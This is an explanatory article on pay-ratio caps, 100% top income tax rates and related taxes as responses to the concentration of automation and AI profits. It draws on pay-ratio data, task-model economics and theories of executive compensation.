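# Pay-ratio caps and 100% top tax rates as answers to inequality from automation profits

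## What a pay-ratio cap and a 100% top tax rate are

A pay-ratio cap is a law that forbids a company from paying an executive more than a fixed multiple of what its workers earn. A 100% top tax rate lets companies pay any amount, but the state takes all of a person's income above a set level. Reformers have proposed both, often under the same name, "maximum wage", to stop income from concentrating at the top. A newer argument for them is that if machines take over work that companies used to pay people for, the savings may go to executives and owners.

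### The pay ratio and four ways to act on it

The pay ratio is the top executive's annual pay divided by the pay of the median (or average) employee of the same company. The median employee is the one in the middle when employees are ranked by pay. At Walmart, chief executive Doug McMillon received $29.2 million in 2025 and the median employee received $30,520, according to *Executive Excess 2026*, the annual pay report of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank. *Executive Excess 2026* gives the ratio as 958 to 1, while these rounded figures give about 957.

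A pay-ratio cap would make a number like that illegal. At 10 to 1, Walmart could pay its chief executive no more than $305,200, and McMillon's actual pay would be lawful only if the median employee earned $2.92 million. Even at 100 to 1, the limit would be about $3.05 million, roughly a tenth of what McMillon got. The limit also depends on whose wage the law multiplies. In an example from the left-wing magazine In These Times, the lowest-paid worker earns $35,000, so a 10-to-1 rule allows the boss $350,000. Multiplying the median wage instead would normally allow more. Either way, the cap raises no revenue. Money the company can no longer pay its chief executive stays in the company, and the board decides whether it goes to workers, shareholders or anything else.

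The 100% rate applies to the person instead of the company. Walmart could still pay McMillon $29.2 million, but he would keep nothing above the threshold, which is why people call that threshold a maximum income. An income tax can also cover more than a pay cap does, including dividends, rents and profits from selling shares. A pay cap does not affect the fortune of a founder who draws no salary and owns a tenth of the stock, but a 100% rate might if the law counts gains on that stock as income.

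A pay-ratio surtax is milder than either. The pay stays legal, but the company owes extra tax when its ratio passes a threshold. This tax usually falls on the company's profits or sales rather than the executive's pay, so it can be far larger than the pay that triggered it. *The Tax Excessive CEO Pay Act*, a summary by Senator Sanders' office of a bill in the US Congress, estimates that Walmart would have owed up to $929 million more in tax for 2024, when it paid McMillon $27.4 million.

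Pay-ratio disclosure is the least demanding measure. The company must publish its ratio, and investors, workers, customers and the press decide how to respond. A 2010 law has required American public companies to publish their ratios since 2018.

### Marginal and average tax rates

A 100% top tax rate is a marginal rate, the share of the next dollar of income that the state takes. A person's average rate, which is total tax divided by total income, is below 100% whenever the first part of that income is taxed at a lower rate or not at all, so the state does not take all of the person's income.

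John Stuart Mill gave an example in his *Principles of Political Economy*, in a passage that Poulin-Litvak's *Félix Adler* reprints. Mill would exempt the first £50 of income and tax the rest at 10%. Somebody with £60 and somebody with £1,000 then both face a marginal rate of 10%, but the first pays £1, an average rate of 1.7%, and the second pays £95, an average rate of 9.5%.

Now suppose a law takes 30% of income up to $1 million and 100% of everything above it:

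| Income before tax | Tax | Average rate | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | 30% | $700,000 |
| $2 million | $1.3 million | 65% | $700,000 |
| $10 million | $9.3 million | 93% | $700,000 |

As income rises above $1 million, the average tax rate approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the person still keeps $700,000. A proposal has to specify whether its ceiling applies before or after tax, because a "$1 million maximum income" in this example leaves $700,000 to spend.

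The gap between the top tax rate and the share of income that high earners pay in tax can be much wider than the brackets alone would produce. Sam Pizzigati, a writer on inequality at the Institute for Policy Studies, gives American figures in *The War on Salaries* (CounterPunch, 2012). In 1955, when the top federal rate was near 90%, the 400 highest earners paid 51.2% of their income in tax. In 2008, when the top rate was 35%, they paid 18.1%. Pizzigati attributes the 2008 gap to loopholes and to the 15% rate on capital gains, which are profits from selling shares and other assets. A 100% top rate with the same exceptions would still leave some of the highest earners' income taxed at much lower rates.

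### What executive pay consists of

Salary is a small part of what a large company gives its chief executive. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the American labour movement, tracks pay at the 350 largest US public companies by sales. For 2024 it projected average pay of $22.98 million, made up as follows:

| Component | Average, 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that vested during the year | $12.52 million | 54% |
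| Gains on share options | $5.66 million | 25% |
| Cash incentives for meeting targets | $3.09 million | 13% |
| Salary | $1.34 million | 6% |
| Bonus | $0.37 million | 2% |

The top two lines are equity pay, which came to 79% of the total. A share award vests when the executive owns the shares outright, usually about three years after the company promises them. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it pays only if the market price rises above that price. A cap that counted only salary would miss nearly all of the total. The average chief executive's salary in the institute's sample was roughly 16 times the $84,000 in wages and benefits of a typical worker in the same industries, and many companies would meet a 20-to-1 salary cap without changing anything.

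Equity pay also makes it hard to say how much an executive earned in a given year. Suppose a company's share price is $50 and its board promises an executive 100,000 shares that vest in three years. The grant counts as $5 million of pay this year if the shares are valued when they are granted. But the executive receives $12 million if the price is $120 when the shares vest, and $2 million if it is $20. Nobody can observe what options are worth on the day they are granted, so analysts estimate their value with a formula, usually the Black-Scholes model, that requires assumptions about share prices and interest rates.

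The Economic Policy Institute therefore publishes two pay-ratio series. "Granted" pay counts equity at its estimated value on the day of the award. "Realized" pay counts shares when they vest and options when the executive exercises them. In 2024 the ratio was 213 to 1 using granted pay and 281 to 1 using realized pay. The gap was much wider in 2012, at 206 and 363. In 2001, after share prices had fallen, the granted ratio was higher, at 326 against 214.

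Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk is the extreme case. It was worth $158.3 billion at its grant-date value and could be worth up to $1 trillion if Tesla meets all its targets, according to HR Reporter's *Including Elon Musk, average S&P 500 CEO pay explodes to $340.1 million*. A law that counts pay at the grant would count the whole award in 2025, before anyone knows whether Musk will receive it in full. If it instead counts pay at vesting, it would count nothing from the award until the shares vest, and then possibly six times as much. Neither choice is obviously right, but the drafters of a cap or surtax have to make one, and companies will arrange their awards around it.

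### How large the ratio is

The Economic Policy Institute's *CEO pay surged in 2025*, by Elise Gould and Josh Bivens, has the newest long American series, in which the ratio rose from 21 to 1 in 1965 to 325 to 1 in 2025. It also reports that average chief-executive pay at the top 350 companies rose 14% in a year to $27.9 million. On the institute's realized measure, the ratio was 31 in 1978, 60 in 1989 and 380 in 2000, at the height of the stock-market bubble, and it peaked at 408 in 2021. The ratio follows share prices closely, as one would expect when most of the pay is equity.

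The institute compares chief executives' pay with that of a "typical worker", meaning the average production or non-supervisory worker in the industries where the 350 companies operate, full-time and all year round, with benefits included. A cap would instead regulate the ratio of each chief executive's pay to that of the company's own median employee. The institute's measure allows comparisons back to 1965, long before companies disclosed anything about their median employee. The early figures are rougher than the recent ones, since they rest on *Wall Street Journal* surveys for selected years, and the institute revises its back data with every edition. The Institute for Policy Studies uses 25 to 1 for 1965, according to InvestmentNews' *CEOs at low-wage corporations earn 614 times median workers’ wage* (2026). The ratio has grown more than tenfold from either starting point.

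Other organizations publish different figures for the same year. The AFL-CIO, the main US trade-union federation, finds an average of 312 to 1 in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large listed companies (Fortune, 2026). The Associated Press and the data firm Equilar survey several hundred chief executives and find that at half the companies a median worker would need 200 years to earn what the chief executive earns in one, according to Newswav's *Average CEO pay rises to $17.7 million*. C-Suite Comp, another data firm, covers about 3,700 public companies, many of them much smaller, and finds a median of 99 to 1, according to The Executive Brief's *CEO pay gap hits 99-to-1 in 2025*.

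| Source of the figure | Companies | Mean or median of the ratios | Ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Policy Institute | 350 largest by sales | Mean | 325 to 1 |
| AFL-CIO | S&P 500, without Tesla's chief executive | Mean | 312 to 1 |
| AFL-CIO | S&P 500, with Tesla's chief executive | Mean | 5,387 to 1 |
| Associated Press and Equilar | Several hundred large companies | Median | 200 to 1 |
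| C-Suite Comp | About 3,700 public companies | Mean | 216 to 1 |
| C-Suite Comp | About 3,700 public companies | Median | 99 to 1 |

Most of the spread comes from the difference between a mean and a median. A mean adds up all the ratios and divides by their number, so a few enormous ones pull it up. Musk's pay was 2,522,203 times that of the median Tesla employee, and Common Dreams quotes an AFL-CIO average of 5,387 to 1 with Tesla included. Divided across some 500 companies, Tesla's ratio adds about 5,000 to the mean. It barely changes the median, because Tesla is just one company in the upper half. The 200 is a better guide to the ordinary large company, while the 312 and the 325 better show how much money goes to chief executives as a group.

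A company's pay ratio depends as much on its median employee's pay as on its chief executive's. In 2024, JPMorgan Chase paid its chief executive $37.7 million and Home Depot paid $15.6 million, yet JPMorgan's ratio was 348 and Home Depot's was 443, according to the Office of Senator Sanders. JPMorgan's ratio was lower because its median employee earns about three times as much as Home Depot's. A rule based on company ratios is therefore harder on retailers and restaurant chains than on banks, and would be even easier on a company that employs only a few well-paid engineers.

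The ratio also changes if the chief executive's pay is compared with that of workers in general instead of the company's own workers. Coca-Cola's chief executive earned some $31 million in 2025, about 1,739 times the company's median pay of $17,947. The median employee across the S&P 500 earned $89,744, according to Business Report's *CEO compensation grows 6% as worker pay gap widens*, which would make the ratio about 348. British headlines generally use the wider comparison. The Green Party's *Maximum 10:1 pay ratio needed say Greens* (2025) gives a ratio of 122 to 1 between the pay of chief executives at Britain's largest listed companies and that of the average full-time worker in the country, but the cap the party wants would apply within each company.

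### From Felix Adler to the campaigns of 2026

The 100% top tax rate is a much older idea than the pay-ratio cap. Felix Adler, a philosopher and social reformer, proposed it in a New York lecture in February 1880, when the United States had no income tax. Adler was answering John Stuart Mill, who wanted one flat rate above an exemption and thought that higher rates on larger incomes would punish people for working harder and saving more. Mill preferred to limit inheritances. Adler argued that a flat rate violated Mill's principle of equal sacrifice. At 3%, a man with $500 gives up $15 that he badly needs, while a man with $500,000 gives up $15,000 and does not notice. Adler wanted the rate to rise with income and reach 100% above a sum "amply sufficient for all the comforts and true refinements of life". He did not specify the sum, and he told the audience that such a tax was not possible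 under the conditions of the time.

The idea returned in emergencies. In 1917 the American Committee on War Finance campaigned for a 100% tax on income above $100,000, in the 1930s Senator Huey Long wanted a $1 million cap on annual income, and in 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for a ceiling of $25,000 after tax. Congress never enacted a 100% rate, but it did set very high ones. *A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future* (Pizzigati, 2018) argues that these did not last because the rich had a more direct stake in cutting them than anyone else had in keeping them. Pizzigati, who has written about a maximum wage since the early 1990s, would therefore start the 100% rate at a set multiple of the minimum wage, so that the rich could keep more only after the lowest-paid earned more. At a 2019 event recorded by the Stone Center on Socio-Economic Inequality (2019), Pizzigati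 made the same case for capping the gap between top and bottom pay within a firm.

The revival of 2025 and 2026 has mostly focused on company pay ratios. In Britain, the Green Party sought a 10-to-1 limit through an amendment to the Employment Rights Bill, and in April 2026 its leader, Zack Polanski, promised to make wider gaps illegal (Carroll, *Green Party Announces Zohran Mamdani-Style Cost-of-Living Policies*, 2026). American campaigners have pursued surtaxes. The Nation (2026) describes a Los Angeles proposal that would start at 50 to 1, and OPB's *Portland debates raising taxes on companies with massive CEO salaries* (2026) covers a council debate in Oregon that November. The 100% top income tax rate still has advocates. Jacobin's *We Desperately Need Maximum Wage Laws* supports it but concedes that few mainstream Democrats have backed even a 70% top rate.

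## How automation raises profits, and who receives them

Economists have a well-developed theory of how automation can raise profits without raising wages. It is harder to determine how much of the added profit goes to top executives, because most of the money that people at the top receive is not pay.

### How a machine turns wages into profit

Economists usually analyse automation with the task model, in the form that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave it. Production consists of many tasks, and each task goes to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Automation means machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

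Take an economy of 100 workers and ten tasks, each of which accounts for a tenth of all spending. People do six of the tasks, so they receive 60% of the income, and the owners of the machines receive 40%. Then machines take over one more task and the labour share drops to 50%. What happens to wages depends on how much output grows:

| Output | Total wages | Wage per worker | Income of machine owners |
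|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, before the change | $6 million | $60,000 | $4 million |
| $10 million, after it | $5 million | $50,000 | $5 million |
| $11 million, after it | $5.5 million | $55,000 | $5.5 million |
| $12 million, after it | $6 million | $60,000 | $6 million |
| $13 million, after it | $6.5 million | $65,000 | $6.5 million |

The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Automation lowers the labour share (the displacement effect) and raises output per worker (the productivity effect). In this example, output has to grow by 20% just to keep wages where they were, and by then the owners' income has grown by half. Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces them as fully as a much cheaper machine would but adds little output. New tasks that only people can do push the labour share back up.

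Who keeps the saving from automation depends on competition. If a task costs a company $20 with a worker and $12 with a machine, and no rival has the machine, the company can keep its old price and the $8 saving. Once every rival can buy the machine, they undercut one another until customers get most of the $8. If only one supplier makes the machine, it can charge almost $8 above its cost and keep nearly all the saving. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described similar possibilities for AI in a speech at Yale in November 2026. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said AI might become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", or the gains might flow to the owners of a handful of winning companies.

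### Why high returns to capital can last

In the textbook growth model, owners' gains from automation are temporary. High returns lead people to save more, the savings pay for more machines, and the return falls until it equals the rate at which savers discount the future. Workers get the remaining benefit, because each now has more capital to work with.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, drop the assumption that savers will supply unlimited capital at a fixed return. In their model, households build up fortunes and sometimes lose them, through bad luck, spending or heirs who start from nothing. The long-run return to wealth, *r*, then stays above the discount rate, *ρ*:

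*r − ρ = p × σ × α*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of losing the fortune, *σ* measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time, and *α* is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises *α*, so it raises the return permanently. If *p* is 4% and *σ* is 2, for example, a rise in *α* from 0.2 to 0.3 widens the gap from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points. Existing fortunes grow faster, and less of the productivity gain is left for wages, which can stagnate or fall.

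The paper then adds investment risk to the model and simulates the automation of routine jobs since 1980. Its measure of inequality at the top rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75% of the increase in American data. If all incomes followed a Pareto distribution, as top incomes do in the model, that change would raise the top 1%'s share of income from about 12% to about 20%.

The 75% is probably too high, because Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation to reproduce the whole fall in the labour share since 1980 and so attribute none of it to other causes. Interest rates on government bonds have also fallen, which seems to conflict with a theory of rising returns. Moll and colleagues answer that wealthy investors mostly hold riskier assets, and estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points over the period.

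### AI, the labour share and wages in 2025 and 2026

The labour share in the American nonfarm business sector was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the preceding year, output per hour rose 2.2%, hourly pay after inflation fell 0.1%, and nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 17.8%. These figures are consistent with the pattern in the task model.

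The timing does not fit AI well, though. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, but it had already been between 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions, globalisation and other forces. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains predate AI. Productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. The JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, whom Phillips quotes, finds that the return on corporate capital moved to a higher level around the pandemic, before most companies used generative AI.

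Reuters quotes Barr as saying there has been "relatively little displacement" so far. Barr also sees some evidence that AI adds jobs, and signs that it is replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) cites 2025 field research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found AI raises these same workers' productivity most. Both can be true, since a tool that lets beginners work like veterans may raise their pay, or it may let the company hire fewer of them.

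The labour share can fall without wages falling, as the last row of the example above shows. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, which measures how easily AI replaces labour. If the elasticity is above 1, more AI lowers the labour share. Wages fall only if the elasticity also exceeds 1/*α*, where *α* is the weight of capital in production. With *α* at one third, that threshold is 3. The paper's calibrated elasticity lies between 1 and 1/*α*, so more AI raises wages but lowers the labour share.

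*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different argument. It proves that a competitive economy has a labour share at which wages are highest, and estimates that the actual share is still above that level, so further automation would raise the average wage. But the paper notes that the average can rise while wages fall in some sectors. The proof also assumes competition, and the fear about AI is that a few companies will face little competition.

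### Where the money goes

The gain from automating a task can reach people through five channels. The broadest is share ownership, which brings dividends and rising share prices. Corporate margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in 2026, according to The News International's *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (2026). Pension funds hold some of the shares, but the wealthiest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned stock, according to Federal Reserve figures.

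Founders are shareholders too, with stakes so large that their fortunes depend almost entirely on the share price. If a company's yearly profit grows by $10 billion and investors value it at 25 times profit, the company becomes worth $250 billion more, and a founder with a tenth of the shares gains $25 billion. None of that gain is pay. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, takes a salary of $1 a year from Meta.

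Executives who did not found their companies share in the profits mainly through equity pay. The engineers and researchers who build AI systems also share in the profits this way, because few people can do the work and companies compete to hire them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This is a competitor's account, but bonuses of that size would be well above what most chief executives of large companies earn in a year.

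The last channel is lower prices, which pass the gain to customers instead of adding it to profits. More of the gain reaches customers this way as competition increases. According to IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026), the Fed's Barr said in November that competition among AI companies had so far kept access fairly broad, but that the leading companies' managers and owners could become much richer if those companies captured most of the returns.

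### How large the executive channel is

Chief executives' pay at the S&P 500 companies equals roughly 0.4% to 0.7% of the companies' combined profit, which is something like $2 trillion a year. If all 500 paid the $27.9 million average that the Economic Policy Institute found at the 350 largest, the total would be about $14 billion. That is probably too high, since smaller companies pay less. Using the Associated Press survey's median of $17.7 million instead gives about $9 billion.

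At Walmart, the chief executive's pay was an even smaller share of profit. Doug McMillon's pay for 2024 was equal to 0.15% of the company's taxable profit, which I estimate at about $18.6 billion. That estimate divides the $929 million that the surtax bill's sponsors say Walmart would have owed for the year by the bill's top rate of five percentage points.

Even if other top managers together received twice as much as chief executives, the combined pay of both groups would be only about 2% of profits. By contrast, each percentage point that the labour share loses moves more than $200 billion a year from workers to owners, because American business output is above $20 trillion a year. That is at least fourteen times the total pay of the S&P 500's chief executives.

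A cap on executive pay would not reach more than 95% of automation profits. It could still matter because executives decide what to automate and how to divide the savings, and their equity pay gives them a stake in how those decisions affect the share price.

### Musk's award, where pay and ownership merge

Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk changes this result considerably. With Musk included, HR Reporter puts average pay for S&P 500 chief executives at $340.1 million, which implies a total of about $170 billion, or 8.5% of the same $2 trillion. Musk's award, valued at $158.3 billion on its grant date, accounts for nearly all of that total.

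The award is formally pay for running a company, but in effect it enlarges an owner's stake. It consists entirely of shares, which Musk earns in stages as Tesla's market value climbs to $8.5 trillion and the company meets operating targets. Two of those targets are a million robots delivered and a million robotaxis in service, so Musk would be collecting a share of the profits from automation.

A 50-to-1 pay-ratio cap would have blocked Musk's award, because Tesla's median employee earned about $63,000 and the cap would have limited his pay to about $3.1 million. But the cap would not limit gains on shares he already owned. He held about an eighth of Tesla when the board proposed the award, and the company was then worth a little over $1 trillion. If its value reaches $8.5 trillion, that older stake will gain about $900 billion, nearly as much as the award at its full $1 trillion.

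### Which instrument reaches which channel

Governments have other ways to tax the gains from automation. A corporate tax applies to a company's profit, and an excess-profits tax applies only to the part above some normal level. A robot tax makes companies pay for owning or using machines that replace labour. A wealth tax takes a percentage of what a person owns, whether or not it produced any income that year.

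| Channel | Pay-ratio cap | 100% top income tax | Corporate or excess-profits tax | Robot tax | Wealth tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends and share gains | No | Dividends yes, gains usually only on sale | Yes | Partly, by making machines dearer | Yes, above the threshold |
| Founders' stakes | No | Usually only on sale | Yes, through lower profits | Partly | Yes |
| Executive pay | Yes | Yes | No, where companies can deduct pay | No | Only what executives save |
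| Pay of scarce technical staff | Only if the cap covers all employees | Yes, above the threshold | No, where companies can deduct pay | No | Only what staff save |
| Lower prices | No | No | Little, if it falls on excess profit | Shrinks the benefit | No |

The pay-ratio cap has the narrowest reach, and automation can loosen it, because replacing a company's lowest-paid workers raises the median wage used to set the limit. A founder who never sells their shares can avoid most of the 100% income tax.

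### What tax theory says about profits, robots and wealth

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, base their analysis on the difference between a normal return, the minimum investors need to put up the money, and a rent, which is anything above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing a rent does not, because the investor would have gone ahead for less. They argue that taxing monopoly profits becomes more valuable if AI markets become concentrated and those profits grow, and that a tax on true rents alone could approach 100% without discouraging investment.

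A cash-flow tax can, in principle, separate rent from the normal return on investment. The company deducts an investment in full when it makes it and pays tax on everything the investment returns. At a rate of 50%, a $100 investment saves the company $50 in tax, so it puts in only $50 of its own money. If the project returns $108, the company keeps $54 after tax, which is still an 8% return on its $50. The government has in effect bought half the project, so it receives half of any rent.

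This works only if the government also bears half of the losses, and Korinek and Lockwood concede that this is hard to achieve. Success is also easy to mistake for rent. Imagine ten companies that each spend $1 billion on an AI system. Nine fail, and the tenth earns $12 billion. The winner's profit looks enormous, but the ten companies together made a 20% return. If they had expected a tax of nearly 100% on the winner's profit and no refund for the losers, none of them would have invested.

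They are less supportive of robot taxes. As long as people remain the economy's main consumers, a tax on machines used in production discourages useful investment and leaves less to share. They would rather tax what AI and robots provide to final consumers, such as robotic cleaning at home. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argue that a robot tax helps only while workers who are too far into their careers to retrain are still in the labour force. The best rate falls to zero once those workers have retired.

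Korinek and Lockwood reverse their advice for a more distant future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of their output in themselves. Taxes on wages and consumption would then miss most of what the economy produces, so the government would have to tax the AI capital directly. A higher tax would allow more consumption now but slow the capital's growth. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. Under other plausible assumptions, it is about 11%.

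An annual wealth tax on people is a poor way to tax rents. At 2%, it takes two-fifths of the income from assets that return 5%, but only a tenth of the income from assets that return 20%. A one-time tax on existing wealth doesn't discourage saving, because the saving has already happened, unless people see the tax coming or expect another one. In the same paper's model, a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing capital. Not all economists accept the case against taxing normal returns. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, whom the paper cites as dissenters, recommend taxing capital income, including normal returns.

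### California's Proposition 40

California voters rejected a one-time wealth tax in November 2026, with 52% against, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Proposition 40 would have taken 5% of the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to replace federal healthcare money that the state was losing. Its main backer was a healthcare workers' union. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets and can be undone only by another ballot measure.

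Google co-founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page began cutting ties with California before voters rejected a tax on billionaires' wealth, ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports. Zuckerberg promised to stay for eight years and arranged a way with Meta to pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax, and critics warned that departures would reduce the state's income tax revenue for years.

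The vote is a less reliable measure of public opinion than it appears, since opponents outspent supporters by ten to one and Brin alone gave more than $100 million. Taxes on high incomes did better that year. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado voters adopted an 8.4% rate above the same level, and California voters extended an existing increase on incomes over $371,000. None of these taxes would collect much from a founder who keeps their shares, which was the gap Proposition 40 aimed to close.

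### Who has proposed caps or 100% rates because of AI

Few people seem to have proposed a pay cap or a 100% income tax specifically as an answer to AI profits. In NationofChange's *Tlaib and Sanders push bill to tax excessive CEO pay*, the sponsors of the Tax Excessive CEO Pay Act cite Musk's award and low wages at Walmart and Starbucks, but don't mention AI. Senator Sanders, one of the sponsors, called for a robot tax when he discussed AI and jobs in October 2025.

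Specialists in AI policy have also mostly proposed other measures. For the years before AI displaces most labour, Korinek and Lockwood list options including public investment funds that buy stakes in AI companies, voluntary pledges by those companies to share exceptional profits, and schemes to give everybody some capital. They do not list limits on executive pay. The closest they come to a 100% rate is the tax on rents, which companies would pay on their profits regardless of what they paid their executives.

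## Whether executives are paid more than they contribute

The argument for taxing rents at close to 100% applies to people as well as companies. If a chief executive who receives $20 million would do the job equally well for $3 million, the other $17 million is rent, and a cap or a tax could remove it without changing how the company runs. But if the company pays $20 million because a rival would otherwise hire the executive away, a cap may leave it with a less capable one. Economists have argued for decades over which case describes most large companies.

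### Managerial power

Bebchuk and Fried (2003), in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, argue that boards do not bargain hard with chief executives. Directors of the 200 largest US companies earned $152,626 on average in 2001. To keep that income, a director had to be on management's list of candidates for the board. The chief executive influenced that list, which was usually the only one shareholders were offered. Most directors owned few shares, so a generous pay package for the chief executive cost them almost nothing. A director with a reputation for haggling over pay was also less likely to be invited onto other boards.

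Shareholders can in theory sell to a buyer who will replace the management, but hostile buyers paid an average premium of 40% in the late 1990s. For a company worth $10 billion, that premium is $4 billion, so saving $20 million a year on a chief executive's pay would not by itself justify a takeover.

In this account, the main limit on pay is outrage, meaning the embarrassment and loss of support that directors and managers suffer when outsiders think a package is indefensible. Companies targeted by shareholder resolutions criticising executive pay in the 1990s cut their chief executives' annual pay by an average of $2.7 million over the next two years. Core, Guay and Thomas, in *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, describe outrage as the theory's only constraint, although Bebchuk and Fried accept that takeovers and the job market impose loose ones.

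Fear of outrage gives executives a reason to hide their pay, a practice Bebchuk and Fried call camouflage. WorldCom, for example, lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, more than $400 million at 2.15% interest when he would have paid over 5% elsewhere. The difference was worth at least $11 million a year, but WorldCom left it out of its pay tables. Companies also used pensions, consulting contracts after retirement and forgiven loans to keep pay out of the figures that journalists and researchers used.

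Pay varies with power as the theory predicts. Studies that Bebchuk and Fried cite find that chief executives who also chair the board earn 20% to 40% more, and that doubling the stake of the largest outside shareholder lowers pay other than salary by 12% to 14%. In another study, 96 of 100 large companies set pay by comparison with a peer group, and most of those aimed for the middle of the group or higher. If every board does this, the middle level of pay rises each year even if management does not improve.

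Critics objected that executives' power was, if anything, declining in the 1990s, when their pay rose fastest. Bebchuk and Fried answer that defences against takeovers grew stronger, and that investors' enthusiasm for share options let executives receive options without taking less cash. They also think shareholders object less when they are getting rich. Weisbach (2007), in *Optimal Executive Compensation versus Managerial Power*, finds the evidence on camouflage fairly persuasive but doubts that reforms would improve pay or company performance as much as Bebchuk and Fried suggest.

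### Talent matching

The rival account starts from the size of the company. If a better chief executive raises a company's value by 0.1%, that person is worth $1 million to a company valued at $1 billion and $1 billion to one valued at $1 trillion. Large companies therefore outbid small ones for the best managers. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, turn this into a formula. They rank companies by size and managers by ability, and match the best manager with the largest company, the second-best with the second-largest, and so on. Each company pays its manager just enough more than the next one down that it has no reason to switch. Adding up these differences from the bottom of the ranking to the top gives each manager's pay:

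*w = D × R^(β/α) × S^(γ − β/α)*

Here *w* is the chief executive's pay, *S* is the value of the company, and *R* is the value of a reference company, the 250th largest. *D* is a constant that depends on how much ability matters. The exponents describe how unequal companies are in size (*α*), how ability is spread among the best managers (*β*), and whether a manager's effect grows in proportion to the company (*γ*). Gabaix and Landier estimate *α* and *γ* at about 1 and *β* at about 2/3, which simplifies the formula to:

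*w = D × R^(2/3) × S^(1/3)*

In their data, the reference company was worth $25 billion and the median chief executive earned $8.34 million. A company worth eight times as much, $200 billion, would pay twice as much, about $16.7 million. But if every company became eight times larger, pay would also rise eightfold, because each company's bid for talent would rise with its size.

The formula attributes the rise in pay to the growth of companies. Between 1980 and 2003, the average value of the 500 largest US companies rose sixfold after inflation, and so did chief executives' pay. Gabaix and Landier add that if rent explained the whole rise, the average chief executive would be taking about 80% of their pay from shareholders, which they find implausible. This judgment rests on intuition, and someone who believes in managerial power might find 80% plausible. Their direct test of the effect of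 governance is more informative. A company whose governance score was two standard deviations worse, a large gap, paid only 11.4% more. They warn that the score measures governance poorly, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

The same model implies that the best managers differ very little in ability. If the 250th-largest company could replace its chief executive for a year with the best one in the country, at no extra cost, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million. The best chief executive would still earn more than six times as much as the 250th. *The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö, 2008) uses a similar model and also concludes that pay differs mostly because companies differ, while differences in ability are small and matter little to shareholders.

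Executives in these models earn what they contribute in a particular sense, which Autor (2026) explains in a set of lecture slides, *Superstars and Mediocrities*. If the best manager suddenly became the worst, every company would have to move one place down the ranking of managers, and the total output lost would exactly equal the fall in that manager's pay. This result follows from the assumption of perfect competition, so it is not evidence that real boards compete this way.

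### What a cap would cost if talent matching is right

Even in the talent-matching account, most top pay is rent, meaning pay beyond what executives could earn outside the top jobs. The best chief executives earn far more than that, so few would quit if a cap cut everyone's pay. But high pay also directs the best managers to the companies where they are worth most, and a cap that bound every large company would stop the largest from outbidding the rest for them.

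That loss is small in the model. If the 500 best managers were assigned at random to the 500 largest companies, the companies' combined value would be about 0.01% lower for each year this lasted, a loss slightly smaller than what they spend on chief executives' pay. A cap on listed companies alone could cause a larger loss, since the best managers might move to private equity or abroad.

Gabaix and Landier also calculate how pay at some companies affects pay at others. If a tenth of companies insist on paying twice as much as others of their size, pay roughly doubles everywhere, because the rest have to match them or accept somebody less able. If a tenth insist on paying half as much, pay falls by only 9%. A few captured boards could therefore raise pay even at companies whose directors bargain hard, so explanations based on board capture and on competition for talent are easier to combine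 than their supporters tend to suggest. The asymmetry also means voluntary pay caps at a minority of companies would do little to lower pay in general.

### Tournaments and fair wages

Both accounts so far concern what the person at the top is worth, but Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen proposed in 1981 that high pay at the top might exist to motivate the people below. In their tournament theory, managers compete for promotion, and each works harder as long as the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the pay gap, outweighs the burden of the extra effort. Suppose working weekends raises a vice-president's chance of becoming chief executive from 50% to 55%. If the promotion brings an extra $10 million, those weekends are worth $500,000 in expected pay, and a cap that reduced the gap to $1 million would lower that to $50,000.

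The theory explains why pay can jump on the day of a promotion even though ability does not. It also implies that the pay gap must be larger when luck plays a bigger part in who is promoted, because extra effort then improves a person's chances less. But a large gap also rewards undermining colleagues, and a company that hires its chief executive from outside denies its own managers the job they were competing for. The incentive affects only people with a realistic chance of promotion, perhaps a few dozen in a company of 100,000.

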